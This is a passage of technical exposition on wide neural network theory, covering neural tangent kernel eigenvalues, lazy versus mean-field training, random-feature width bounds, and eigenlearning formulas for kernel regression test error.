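They also tested the exponential law on 512 MNIST digits. The kernel's largest eigenvalue was 0.0457 and belonged to an almost constant function, while the next two were 0.00108 and 0.00078. They set the target to the network's initial function plus a multiple of the second eigenfunction, so that in theory the error would shrink along a single direction at a single rate. They trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider networks stayed closer to that path. The narrower ones converged faster than predicted, possibly because their kernels grew during training, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate.

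### The circle again

For ReLU neurons on the circle, with weights on the unit circle and E[a²] = 1, training the hidden weights adds the term cos t · (π − t)/2π to the kernel, where t is the angle between the inputs. The factor (π − t)/2π is the kernel of step-function neurons. Its eigenvalues are 1/4 at frequency 0, 1/(π²m²) at odd m, and zero at the other even frequencies. Multiplying by cos t replaces each eigenvalue with the average of the eigenvalues at the two neighbouring frequencies. At frequency 2 this average is (1/π² + 1/(9π²))/2 ≈ 0.0563, and adding the random feature eigenvalue of 0.0113 gives a total of 0.0675.

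| Frequency m | Random feature eigenvalue | Tangent kernel eigenvalue | Time to 1% error, random features | Time to 1% error, tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 0.203 | 45 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 74 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.0113 | 0.0675 | 409 | 68 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | never | never |
| 4 | 0.00045 | 0.0081 | 10,200 | 570 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.0017 | 180,000 | 2,700 |

The times are for η = 1 and unlimited data. At every even frequency the tangent kernel's eigenvalue is

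(m² + 2)/(π²(m² − 1)²)

which is m² + 2 times the random feature eigenvalue. It decays like m^−2 instead of m^−4, because the hidden weights' features contain h', and the derivative of a ReLU jumps. High frequencies gain the most from training the hidden layer, although they still come last.

The m^−2 rate is the two-dimensional case of the ℓ^−d rate that Bietti and Bach proved for the tangent kernel. With the odd degrees restored, a target needs one fewer square-integrable derivative to have a finite norm under the tangent kernel than under the random feature kernel. This lowers the requirement from two derivatives to one on the circle, but only from 26 to 25 in 50 dimensions.

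The eigenvalue at frequency 3 is still zero. The step function h' is a constant plus an odd function, and multiplying by x turns these into a linear function plus an even one, which the bias-free network could already produce. Adding a trainable bias b_j inside each neuron makes the eigenvalue positive, even if the bias starts at zero. The network's derivative with respect to b_j, (1/√k) a_j h'(w_j·x), adds the term (π − t)/2π to the kernel, and that term has eigenvalue 1/(9π²) ≈ 0.0113 at frequency 3.

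Without a bias, the network can still fit cos 3θ on 51 evenly spaced points, as it could with a frozen hidden layer, because the eigenvalues of the matrix K_NTK/n can differ from those of the kernel. The relevant eigenvalue of the matrix is about 0.0001, the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues at every frequency whose cosine equals cos 3θ at those points. The training error therefore goes to zero, but about 700 times more slowly than for a target of frequency 2.

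### Why the weights barely move

All of this assumes that the derivatives keep their starting values, which they nearly do in a wide network. If the weights start with a typical size of 1, the derivative of f with respect to any single weight is of order 1/√k. The prediction errors and the kernel are both of order 1, so the time needed to learn a given eigenfunction doesn't depend on k. During that time each weight moves by about 1/√k. In a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, a weight of size 1 changes by about 0.01.

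Moving one neuron's weights changes its contribution to the output by about (1/√k)·(1/√k) = 1/k. These changes combine to reduce the loss, so k of them add up to a change of order 1 in the output.

The terms the Taylor expansion leaves out are smaller. One of them, (1/√k) Σ_j Δa_j h'(w_j·x) (Δw_j·x), has k summands of size k^(−3/2), so it is at most of order 1/√k and vanishes as the network widens. The kernel is an average over neurons of quantities that each shift by about 1/√k, so it also shifts by at most that order. A ReLU's derivative jumps at zero, but only about a 1/√k fraction of neurons have w_j·x close enough to zero, within about 1/√k, to switch on or off at a given input.

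The kernel may change even less. If the a_j are equally likely to be positive or negative, the shifts of order 1/√k have opposite signs in neurons with opposite a_j. They largely cancel in the average and leave a change of order 1/k. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, measured the change in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained for about 131,000 steps on 128 MNIST digits. Their theory bounds the change by 1/√k, but the measured rate was closer to 1/k. The kernel of a finite network at initialisation differs from its infinite-width limit by more, about 1/√k. Consistent with this, they found that a network's own starting kernel K̂_NTK predicted its training better than the limit K_NTK.

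### The theorems and their conditions

Jacot and colleagues proved two results for fully connected networks of any fixed depth, in a limit where the hidden layers become infinitely wide one after another. First, if the activation function is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, the random kernel K̂_NTK at initialisation converges to a fixed kernel that depends only on the activation, the depth and the variance of the starting weights. Second, if the activation is also twice differentiable with a bounded second derivative, the kernel stays at that limit throughout a training time T. This requires the size of the prediction error, integrated over the training time, to stay bounded as the widths grow, which it does with squared loss because the error only shrinks. The ReLU doesn't meet the smoothness condition, but they believed that the condition was only a convenience for the proof.

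Lee and colleagues let all hidden layers widen together and placed no limit on training time. They assumed squared loss, inputs of length at most 1, a kernel matrix on the training inputs with a positive smallest eigenvalue, and a learning rate below a threshold. With the loss used here, that threshold is 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of K_NTK/n. Then, with probability as close to 1 as desired, three quantities stay of order 1/√k throughout training: the gap between the outputs of the network and its linearisation, the change in the kernel, and the distance the weights have moved, divided by √k.

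The condition on the smallest eigenvalue can fail, as it does for a ReLU network without bias and three pairs of opposite points on the circle. The odd part of any function in the linearised model is linear, so it has only two free coefficients to match the three differences between the labels of opposite points. The model therefore can't fit arbitrary labels, and the kernel matrix must have a zero eigenvalue. Jacot and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen with biases and distinct inputs on a sphere, for any activation that isn't a polynomial.

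The theorems also assume a fixed dataset as the width grows. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the gap between a network and its linearisation grew with the number of training examples and shrank with the width, so a width large enough for 128 images may be too small for 50,000.

Celli (2026) sharpened the rates at initialisation, proving in *Wide neural networks with general weights* that the distribution of an untrained network's outputs approaches its Gaussian limit at a rate of 1/√k in the width k, even if the weights aren't Gaussian. The weights must be independent with enough finite moments, the biases Gaussian and the activation Lipschitz, and there are further conditions when the bound covers several inputs at once. The depth may grow with the width, up to the order of the cube root of log k. In some special cases, such as a ReLU network with Gaussian weights at a single input,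 the bound improves to depth divided by width. These rates apply to the network before training, so they don't determine how quickly the tangent kernel's change during training shrinks with width.

### What the trained network converges to

When the linearised model has trained to convergence, its prediction is

f(x) = f_0(x) + Σ_i c_i K_NTK(x, x_i), with c = K_NTK⁻¹ (y − f_0)

where y and f_0 in the second formula are the lists of labels and initial outputs at the training inputs. Averaged over the random starting weights, f_0 is zero, and the average prediction is kernel regression with K_NTK and no ridge. A penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights would give kernel ridge regression with δ > 0.

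A single network keeps some of its random initial function between the training points, so two networks that fit the same labels will disagree there. Lee and colleagues showed that these predictions have a Gaussian distribution with an explicit formula, but that it isn't, in general, the posterior of any Bayesian model. When only the output weights train, their distribution is the posterior that Williams computed. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, removed f_0 by starting the neurons in pairs with equal w_j and opposite a_j, which makes the initial output exactly zero. The kernel has the same infinite-width limit, since a_j enters it only as a_j².

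### Lazy training

Chizat and colleagues called this behaviour lazy training and argued that width is not its real cause. Consider one small step of gradient descent on any smooth model with squared loss. The step lowers the loss by a relative amount of order η‖Df‖², where Df is the derivative of the model's function with respect to its weights. It changes Df itself by a relative amount of at most about η‖f_0 − f⋆‖·‖D²f‖, where D²f is the second derivative. The loss can fall a long way before the features change if

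‖f_0 − f⋆‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² is much smaller than 1.

Multiplying the model's output by a constant α also multiplies both derivatives by α, so the ratio falls like 1/α, provided that the initial output stays bounded. When α is large, a small change in the weights produces the required change in the output, and the model stays close to its linearisation. Chizat and colleagues proved that if f_0 = 0, then over a fixed training time the weights move by order 1/α and the output stays within order 1/α of the linearised model's. This applies to networks of any width and to models that aren't networks.

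The effect of width depends on the factor s(k) that multiplies the sum over the k neurons. If the neurons' contributions have mean zero at the start, the expected ratio is at most of order 1/√k + 1/(k·s(k)). With the usual choice s(k) = 1/√k, both terms go to zero as the network widens, so it becomes lazier. With s(k) = 1/k, the second term stays at 1 at every width, so the bound no longer implies that the network is lazy.

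### Dividing by k instead of √k

Suppose, then, that the network is f(x) = (1/k) Σ_j a_j h(w_j·x), and that the learning rate is ηk instead of η. The larger learning rate makes up for the smaller derivatives. The output weights now move at the speed

da_j/dt = −(η/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) h(w_j·x_i)

which contains no factor of 1/√k. The hidden weights speed up in the same way, so every weight can move by an amount of order 1, however large k is.

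The equation for df/dt doesn't change. The kernel in it is still the average over neurons of h(w_j·x) h(w_j·x') + a_j² (x·x') h'(w_j·x) h'(w_j·x') at the current weights, so 1/√k and 1/k networks with the same starting weights start with the same kernel. They differ in how far the neurons move while f changes by a given amount. In the limit of large k, the kernel stays fixed under 1/√k, but under 1/k it changes as the neurons move, and the features adapt to the target. The eigenfunctions then also change during training, so the solution no longer has a separate exponential for each one. Theorists call the 1/k limit the mean-field limit and describe it by following the distribution of the neurons' weights over time.

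Chizat and colleagues compared the two factors on a synthetic task with 100-dimensional inputs and a target made of three ReLU neurons. With 1/√k, test error rose as the network widened, while with 1/k it stayed fairly close to zero at large widths.

### Can an infinitely wide network learn features?

A common objection to infinite-width theory is that infinitely wide networks can't learn features, so the theory leaves out what makes deep learning work. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, agreed with part of this objection, calling the frozen features "a fatal weakness" of the tangent kernel as a model of networks in practice. Engineers often pretrain a network on one task, keep its hidden layers, and fit a new output layer for another. In the tangent kernel limit, the inner products of the hidden features after pretraining are the same as at random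 initialisation, so pretraining has no effect on the second task.

The calculation with 1/k shows that the weakness comes from the scaling, not from infinite width. Yang and Hu extended the point to deep networks. They let the factor in front of each layer's weights, the size of the initial weights and the learning rate each scale as any power of the width. Some choices make the outputs blow up, and others leave the function unchanged by training. Under every remaining choice, in the infinite-width limit, either the last hidden layer's features change by an amount that doesn't vanish or the function follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both.

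They proved this for tanh and for a smoothed ReLU, when the number of training steps doesn't grow with the width. Some restriction on the activation is necessary, because if h(t) = t and only the hidden weights train, the network is exactly linear in those weights, so its kernel is fixed even though its features can move. The limit on training time also matters. In a toy model that Yang and Hu cite, a large learning rate takes a network out of the kernel regime after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the width.

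In Yang and Hu's classification, PyTorch's default settings give a kernel limit. The learning rate has to shrink like 1/k to keep the outputs from blowing up, and as k grows, the features then change less and less during training. Yang and Hu proposed a different set of powers, the maximal update parametrisation, which lets every layer change as much as it can without blowing up and matches the 1/k network when there is one hidden layer. Any choice that learns features must start from a function that tends to zero as the width grows, so the Gaussian process at initialisation disappears in these limits. The 1/k network starts this way because it averages k contributions with random signs.

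The objection that infinitely wide networks do not learn features is still correct for the 1/√k scaling, and Celli cites it as a motive for studying other scalings and starting weights. It is out of date as a statement about infinite width in general. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe it as widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features. A finite network can lie anywhere between the fixed-kernel and feature-learning limits, and Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that whether there is a sharp transition between them depends on the model. To find where a practical network lies, one has to measure how much its kernel changes during training.

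## How many random features are enough

The eigenvalues and eigenfunctions are those of K, the infinite-width kernel. A network with k neurons has a somewhat different kernel, K̂. When the hidden layer is frozen, we can locate this difference exactly, and theorists have proved bounds on the width at which it stops affecting predictions. That width is near √n in some bounds and near n in others, because the bounds rest on different assumptions about the target and the input dimension.

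### Factoring the feature matrix

The expansion of a single neuron applies to every entry of the feature matrix:

Ψ_ij = Σ_m φ_m(x_i) √λ_m ζ_m(w_j)

In matrix form,

Ψ = Φ Λ^(1/2) Z

Φ has a row for each training input and a column for each eigenfunction. Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. Z has a row for each eigenfunction and a column for each neuron, with entries ζ_m(w_j). The two kernel matrices are then

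K̂ = ΨΨᵀ/k = Φ Λ^(1/2) (ZZᵀ/k) Λ^(1/2) Φᵀ

K = Φ Λ Φᵀ

K̂ and K differ only in that K̂ has ZZᵀ/k where K has the identity matrix. The (l, m) entry of ZZᵀ/k is the average of ζ_l(w_j) ζ_m(w_j) over the k neurons. Because the ζ functions are orthonormal over the weights, the expected value of each entry is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. By the law of large numbers, each entry approaches its expected value as k grows, with an error of about 1/√k if the products have finite variance.

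*Benign Overfitting and Noisy Features* (Li, Su and Sejdinovic, 2021) uses this factorisation for features drawn from a Gaussian process, so the entries of Z are all independent standard Gaussians. With real neurons, only the columns of Z are independent. On the circle, for instance, a column's two entries at frequency 1 are √2 cos ω and √2 sin ω, which determine the rest of the column.

Every entry converges, but the whole matrix never gets close to the identity, because it has infinitely many rows and rank at most k. The block for the first p eigenfunctions is close to the identity once k is much larger than p, but for any k there are later blocks that are not. These errors have a limited effect on K̂ because the factors of Λ^(1/2) multiply the error in entry (l, m) by √(λ_l λ_m).

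### Strong eigenfunctions come first

The infinite network produces φ_i from output weights proportional to ζ_i(w). Giving k random neurons the same output weights produces

u(x) = (1/(k√λ_i)) Σ_j ζ_i(w_j) g(w_j, x)

Averaged over draws of the weights, u is exactly φ_i. On the circle, every neuron has the same mean square output, S = Σ_m λ_m = 1/4, and the mean squared error of u is

(S/λ_i − 1)/k

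With k ReLU neurons, the error is 3/k at frequency 1, 21/k at frequency 2 and 554/k at frequency 4. Reaching an error of 1% therefore takes 300 neurons at frequency 1, about 2,100 at frequency 2 and about 55,000 at frequency 4.

Least squares does better than this because it can choose output weights that cancel the strong eigenfunctions leaking into u. Only the leakage from weaker ones is hard to remove. Mei and colleagues prove a high-dimensional version of this rule: k random neurons capture the first M eigenfunctions if k is much larger than M and also much larger than

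(1/λ_M) Σ_(m>M) λ_m

As a rough guide for the circle, this ratio is about 0.6 at frequency 4, where S/λ_i was 555. So k only needs to be well above 7, the number of eigenfunctions up to that frequency. On a high-dimensional sphere, there are so many weak eigenfunctions that the sum of their eigenvalues stays large, and the ratio matters a great deal.

The feature matrix preserves each inner product between inputs with an error of about 1/√k, and its rank is at most k. Its columns are not separate eigenfunctions, because every ReLU neuron on the circle mixes the frequencies in the same proportions, whichever way its weights point.

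### Random neurons and the top k eigenfunctions

A network of width k approximates K differently from a model with the top k eigenfunctions of K, although both have rank k and the second is a common shortcut for thinking about the first. On the circle, keeping the top three eigenfunctions always gives the same kernel, whose average on the diagonal is 0.226 instead of 0.25. Three random neurons give the correct average of 0.25, but the kernel changes with each draw, and each neuron has a component at every even frequency.

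For functions with squared norm at most 1, the top k eigenfunctions give the smallest worst-case mean squared error of any k functions. Dropping a function's components beyond the kth gives an error of at most λ_(k+1). To use these eigenfunctions, we have to know the data distribution and solve for its eigenfunctions, but we can use random neurons without doing either.

Bach proved that random features can do nearly as well as the best possible features. The upper and lower bounds on the number of features needed for a given worst-case error depend only on the eigenvalues and agree up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound holds for any choice of features, and the upper bound holds for random features drawn independently from a particular distribution suited to the data.

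### Effective dimension

For K̂ to be close to K in every direction at once, the width k has to be much larger than n. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Deformed semicircle law and concentration of nonlinear random matrices*, prove that the largest error in any direction is of order √(n/k). They assume Gaussian weights, nearly orthogonal inputs and a Lipschitz activation, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 on Gaussian inputs. As k/n goes to infinity, the training and test errors of random feature regression approach those of regression with K. When k is proportional to n, the largest error doesn't shrink to zero.

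Ridge regression ignores many of those directions, though. Write τ = δ/n. With plentiful data the model keeps the fraction λ_i/(λ_i + τ) of the target along φ_i, and the sum of these fractions is the effective dimension:

D(τ) = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + τ)

An eigenfunction adds almost 1 to the sum if its eigenvalue is far above the threshold τ and almost nothing if it is far below, so D(τ) roughly counts the directions in use. For ReLU neurons on the circle, D is about 3.8 at τ = 0.01 and about 8.4 at τ = 0.0001, so even an infinitely wide network uses only about eight directions at the smaller ridge.

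The usual summary of D is an exponent γ between 0 and 1 such that D(τ) grows no faster than τ^(−γ) as τ shrinks. The value γ = 1 always works, because D(τ) is at most Σ_i λ_i/τ. If the ith eigenvalue falls like i^(−1/γ), the exponent is γ. The ReLU eigenvalues on the circle fall like i^(−4), so γ = 1/4. On the sphere in 50 dimensions they eventually fall like i^(−52/49), so γ is about 0.94, close to the worst case of γ = 1.

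### Matching the kernel's rate with √n log n features

Rahimi and Recht's early bound on the error of random features was of order 1/√n + 1/√k, which suggests that the number of features k has to grow in proportion to the number of training examples n. Rudi and Rosasco proved in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* (2018) that far fewer features are enough for squared loss. With a ridge of δ = √n and about √n log n features, the test error exceeds that of the best function of finite norm by at most a constant times 1/√n. Exact kernel ridge regression has the same guarantee, and no method can improve on the rate in the worst case. Ignoring logarithms, training with random features takes time of order n² instead of n³ and memory of order n^1.5 instead of n².

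The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The labels are bounded, or at least have tails that fall exponentially.
- The features are continuous and never exceed some bound B. Cosine features meet this condition, and so do ReLU neurons on bounded inputs if their weight vectors have length 1, but ReLU neurons with Gaussian weights do not.
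- Among the functions of finite norm, one has the smallest test error. For a kernel with no zero eigenvalues, this amounts to assuming that Σ_i v_i²/λ_i is finite, where the v_i are the target's coefficients.

The √n comes from the size of the ridge. Multiply the component along each eigenfunction by a factor that is near 1 if its eigenvalue is above τ and near 0 if it is below, so that only errors in the directions in use count. K̂ is still an average of k independent terms, one for each neuron, and the size of a neuron's term is now

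q(w) = Σ_i λ_i ζ_i(w)²/(λ_i + τ)

We call this the neuron's score. Concentration inequalities for averages of random matrices show that the reweighted K̂ is close to the reweighted K once k exceeds the largest score by a logarithmic factor. The sum Σ_i λ_i ζ_i(w)² is the neuron's mean square output, which is at most B², so no score exceeds B²/τ. With δ = √n, the threshold τ is 1/√n and this bound becomes B²√n.

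### Drawing neurons to suit the data

The average score over all neurons is D(τ), because each ζ_i has mean square 1. The bound B²/τ can be much larger, and then a few neurons with high scores determine the required width. Bach's solution, as Rudi and Rosasco state it, is to draw neurons with probability proportional to their scores and divide each neuron's output by √(q(w)/D(τ)). The division leaves K unchanged and gives every new neuron the same score, D(τ). The required width then falls from about 1/τ to about D(τ), each times a logarithm.

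On the circle with uniformly random weight directions, every neuron already has the same score by symmetry, so there is nothing to gain. *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (Wang, 2026) simulates a case where the choice of features matters. The inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the kernel is periodic, with sines and cosines as eigenfunctions. One option is to make each random feature a single sine or cosine, picked with probability proportional to its eigenvalue. The model then cannot represent a frequency until it has been drawn, and the cosine of frequency 10, with an eigenvalue of about 0.0001, comes up once in about 16,000 draws. The other option is to make each feature a bump at a random point of the interval. Every bump contains every frequency, and the average over bumps gives the same kernel. With 2,048 training examples, about 32 bumps matched the error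 of the exact kernel in all nine settings that Wang tried, while the single sines and cosines needed many more features when the target was rough.

In general the scores depend on the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, which are unknown for real data. Estimating the scores from the training inputs requires inverting the matrix K + δI_n, which random features are meant to avoid, so practical versions approximate this computation. Nyström sampling gets some of the same benefit with less computation by using K(x, x_i) for a random subset of the training inputs as its features. Rudi and Rosasco note that it needs about √n log n features in the worst case, as random features do, and can need fewer when the problem is easier.

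### Targets with infinite norm

Rudi and Rosasco also proved faster rates for smoother targets, with smoothness measured by a second exponent r. A target has exponent r if v_i = λ_i^r b_i for some numbers b_i with Σ_i b_i² finite. The case r = 1/2 is equivalent to the target having a finite norm. Their results cover r from 1/2 to 1, which excludes, for example, a target with a sharp edge under a ReLU kernel.

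Wang extends the theory to r between 0 and 1/2. The error still falls at the best possible rate, n^(−2r/(2r+γ)), if 2r + γ is greater than an index that measures how large the eigenfunctions can become at individual inputs. This index lies between γ and 1. Earlier proofs for random features needed 2r + γ to be at least 1. If all eigenfunctions stay below a common bound, the index equals γ and the result covers every r between 0 and 1/2. The same rate holds for heavy-tailed noise with a finite third moment, but only at larger sample sizes.

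The table shows the widths that guarantee the best rate, without logarithmic factors. Matched sampling means drawing neurons by their scores.

| r | γ | Excess error | Features, ordinary sampling | Features, matched sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | n^−0.5 | n^0.5 | n^0.5 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | n^−0.8 | n^0.8 | n^0.2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | n^−0.89 | n^0.56 | n^0.56 |
| 0.1 | 1/4 | n^−0.44 | n^2.2 | n^0.56 |

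For the rough target in the last row, the guarantee for ordinary sampling requires more features than there are training examples, which defeats the purpose of using them. With matched sampling and bounded eigenfunctions, the required number of features always grows more slowly than n. Wang checked the predicted error rates with matched features. For r = 0.1 and Gaussian noise, the error fell like n^−0.441, against a prediction of n^−0.444. The agreement was looser for r = 0.75, where the measured exponent was −0.808 and the predicted one was −0.857.

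These widths are sufficient, but Rudi and Rosasco say they have no matching lower bound on the number of features. They tested their formula by counting how many matched features brought the error within 5% of the exact kernel's, for n between 1,000 and 10,000. The counts agreed with the predicted growth to within one standard deviation.

### High-dimensional spheres

All the rates so far are for a fixed input dimension d and growing n. Mei and colleagues let d grow too, with n and k growing as powers of d. The inputs and weight vectors have the same distribution, uniform on either the sphere or the corners of a cube. As before, there are about d^ℓ/ℓ! eigenfunctions of degree ℓ, with eigenvalues of order d^(−ℓ).

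Suppose the smaller of n and k lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and the other is larger by at least a small power of d. Then the model learns the target's polynomial part of degree ℓ or less and essentially none of the rest. The test error is σ² plus the mean square of the higher-degree part, up to terms that vanish as d grows. For example, with d^2.5 samples and a much wider network, the model learns the part of degree two or less, and adding more neurons does not help it learn more.

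Samples and neurons play almost symmetric roles because transposing the factorisation Ψ = Φ Λ^(1/2) Z swaps Φ with Z and leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Too few neurons therefore blur the weak eigenfunctions in the same way as too few samples do.

Mei and colleagues tested this at d = 50 with a noiseless target whose mean square was 1, with degrees 1 and 2 contributing 0.4 each and degrees 3 and 4 contributing 0.1 each. The theorem predicts an error of 0.6 when the smaller of n and k is between 50 and 2,500, 0.2 up to 125,000, and 0.1 up to 6.25 million. In the simulations, the error was still clearly above zero when n and k were both near 125,000. The plot of errors looked the same with n and k exchanged. The error was very high along the line n = k, a case the theorem excludes.

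### The unlearned part of the kernel acts as a ridge

In these experiments δ was zero, so the model fitted every label exactly. It generalised anyway because the kernel supplies its own ridge. Split the kernel matrix into the part from the learned eigenfunctions and the part from all the others. In high dimensions, two different random inputs are nearly orthogonal, and for such pairs the high-degree part of the kernel is close to zero. On the diagonal it is close to a constant, the sum of the unlearned eigenvalues. This part of the matrix is therefore nearly a multiple of the identity, which is how a ridge enters the formula. Mei and colleagues prove that kernel ridge regression with ridge δ behaves like regression on unlimited data with a ridge of

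δ + Σ_(i>m) λ_i

where m is the number of learned eigenfunctions.

For ReLU neurons in 50 dimensions, the eigenvalues above degree 1, counted with multiplicity, sum to about 0.09. With 350 training examples and δ = 0, the threshold is 0.09/350 ≈ 0.00026. The linear eigenvalue of 0.005 is well above the threshold, so the model keeps about 95% of the linear part. The degree 2 eigenvalue of 0.000062 is below the threshold but not far below, so the model still keeps about a fifth of the quadratic part. The theorem's steps are sharp only in the limit of large d, and at d = 50 they are still quite gradual.

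### Why √n can be enough when n is not too many

Mei and colleagues find that matching the kernel takes k much larger than n, whereas Rudi and Rosasco find that √n log n is enough. Both are right. Rudi and Rosasco's bound is of the form

C·(squared norm of the target)/√n

where C may depend on d. A polynomial of degree ℓ and mean square 1 on the sphere has a squared norm of order d^ℓ, because its eigenvalue is of order d^(−ℓ). Even if C didn't grow with d, the bound would be smaller than 1, the error from predicting zero everywhere, only when √n exceeds d^ℓ. Ignoring logarithms, that is the point at which √n random features can capture degree ℓ according to Mei and colleagues.

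For example, when n = d^4.5, the exact kernel learns polynomials up to degree 4, but a network with k = √n = d^2.25 features learns them only up to degree 2. The two do equally well on a quadratic target, and the bound is informative. If the target also has parts of degree 3 and 4, only the kernel learns them. The bound still holds for such a target, but it is of order d^0.75 or more, which is too large to be informative.

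The √n result describes how fast the worst error over all targets of a given norm shrinks, ignoring constants and keeping d fixed. The result for spheres gives the error on one target in a dimension that grows with the data. For random features to do as well as the kernel on any target, k should be at least several times n. Making the network wider than that does not change the test error.

### What the rates leave out

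A rate does not specify the constants in a bound. Rudi and Rosasco's bound on the excess error is c₁ log²(18/p)/√n, where p is the probability that the bound fails. If c₁ were 1, the bound would be 0.35 with 10,000 examples and p = 0.05. That is a weak guarantee for labels of +1 and −1, where predicting zero has an error of 1, though the actual error may be far lower.

The required feature count also includes an unspecified constant factor. On Rahimi and Recht's forest-cover dataset, √n log n is about 9,500. They used 5,000 cosine features, which is the same order of magnitude, but got about five times the error of the exact method. The theorem allows this, since the constant could be 10 or the target could have a very large norm.

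The bounds are also the same for all targets that share a norm and an exponent r, although one target can lie almost entirely along the strongest eigenfunction and another mostly along weak ones. Predicting the error on a given task at a given n and k requires the individual coefficients v_i and an average-case calculation rather than a worst-case one.

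## Calculating average test error at infinite width

At infinite width, an approximate formula gives the average test error on a particular task in terms of n, δ, σ², the eigenvalues λ_i and the target's coefficients v_i, with no unspecified constants. The usual derivations treat the eigenfunctions' values at the training inputs as independent Gaussian numbers, which they aren't for any common kernel.

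### The equations

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, write the formula in three steps. The first is to solve for the effective ridge κ:

Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + δ/κ = n

The left side falls steadily as κ grows, so there is at most one positive solution. The second step gives each eigenfunction a learnability between 0 and 1:

L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ)

The third gives the test error, averaged over random training sets:

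test error = [n/(n − Σ_i L_i²)] · [Σ_i (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ²]

With unlimited data, the model kept the fraction λ_i/(λ_i + δ/n) of the target along φ_i. With limited data, κ replaces δ/n. κ is always larger than δ/n, because the first equation rearranges to κ = δ/(n − Σ_i L_i), and it stays positive even at δ = 0 if the kernel has more than n non-zero eigenvalues. If the first m eigenvalues are far above κ and the others far below it, κ is about (δ + Σ_(i>m) λ_i)/(n − m). When n is much larger than m, this is the threshold that Mei and colleagues proved for high-dimensional spheres. For their kind of problem with ReLU neurons, 50 dimensions and 350 examples, solving the equation gives κ ≈ 0.00024, compared with 0.00026 for the simpler threshold.

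The second bracket in the test error is the error that would remain if we averaged the predictions of many models, each trained on its own dataset. The average fitted coefficient along φ_i is L_i v_i, so the average model misses (1 − L_i)v_i. The σ² term comes from noise in the test label.

The first bracket, the overfitting coefficient, accounts for the scatter between training sets. If E is the test error, the fitted coefficient along φ_i has variance L_i² E/n. E appears here because anything the model has failed to learn, whether label noise or weak eigenfunctions, disturbs the fit as noise would. The test error is the second bracket plus all these variances, so

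E = Σ_i (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ² + (E/n) Σ_i L_i²

and solving for E gives the formula. For a target of zero and labels of pure noise with variance 1, the test error is exactly the overfitting coefficient. It becomes very large when n learnabilities are close to 1 and the others close to 0, which happens if the eigenvalues drop sharply after the nth. This is the source of the double descent peak. A larger ridge or a more gradual decay of the eigenvalues lowers it.

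The same calculation gives the train error, which is (δ/(nκ))² times the test error, whatever the target.

### Treating eigenfunctions as Gaussian numbers

Over random inputs, each φ_i(x) has mean square 1, and different eigenfunctions are uncorrelated. The Gaussian universality assumption is that replacing all the values φ_i(x_j) by independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 leaves the average train and test errors unchanged. The calculation then doesn't depend on the shapes of the eigenfunctions.

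The assumption is not literally true. The entries in one column of Z are the values of different eigenfunctions at the same input, so they depend on each other, and on the circle one eigenfunction is the constant 1. Random matrix theory still gives a reason to expect a good approximation, because many quantities computed from a large random matrix depend only on the mean and variance of its entries, much as in the central limit theorem. Simon and colleagues also point out that their derivation uses only the symmetry of the distribution and the fact that certain large sums stay close to their averages, which is less than full Gaussianity. They knew of no satisfying explanation of why the assumption works on realistic data, and relied on its agreement with experiments.

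Barzilai and Shamir (2023), in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, object that eigenfunctions of common kernels can be very far from Gaussian. For a single Gaussian input with variance 1 and the kernel exp(−(3/8)(x − x')²), they show that the third and all higher moments of φ_i grow exponentially with i, so φ_i is small at most inputs and very large at a few. For uniform data on the sphere in three dimensions, the third moments of the spherical harmonics also grow without limit. Assuming Gaussian values can therefore make the kernel matrix look better behaved than it is and the predicted error too small. The objection is strongest for eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, but these affect the fit mostly through their sum, and the proofs that avoid the Gaussian assumption use this.

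### Removing one eigenfunction

Simon and colleagues derive the equations by removing one eigenfunction from the kernel and examining what changes. They set the ridge to zero and restore it at the end, but the argument also works if they keep the ridge throughout.

Let u_i be the list of the n values of φ_i at the training inputs, and let A = K + δI_n = Σ_i λ_i u_i u_iᵀ + δI_n. Without noise, the labels are y = Σ_j v_j u_j, and the kernel ridge formula gives the fitted coefficient along φ_i:

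Σ_j T_ij v_j, with T_ij = λ_i u_iᵀ A⁻¹ u_j

So T_ij measures how much of the target's jth component ends up in the ith fitted coefficient. When i and j differ, its average is zero, because u_i and -u_i are equally likely under the Gaussian assumption, and replacing one with the other reverses the sign of T_ij but leaves A unchanged.

For T_ii, let A_i be A without the term λ_i u_i u_iᵀ, and let s_i = u_iᵀ A_i⁻¹ u_i. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after adding one such term, leads to

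T_ii = λ_i/(λ_i + 1/s_i)

This has the form of a learnability. Under the assumption, u_i is independent of A_i and has independent entries, so for large n, s_i is close to the trace of A_i⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries). Removing one eigenfunction out of very many hardly changes that trace, so 1/s_i is close to κ = 1/Tr(A⁻¹) for every i.

To find κ, add up the T_ii:

Σ_i T_ii = Tr[K(K + δI_n)⁻¹] = n − δ Tr(A⁻¹) = n − δ/κ

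This is the first equation.

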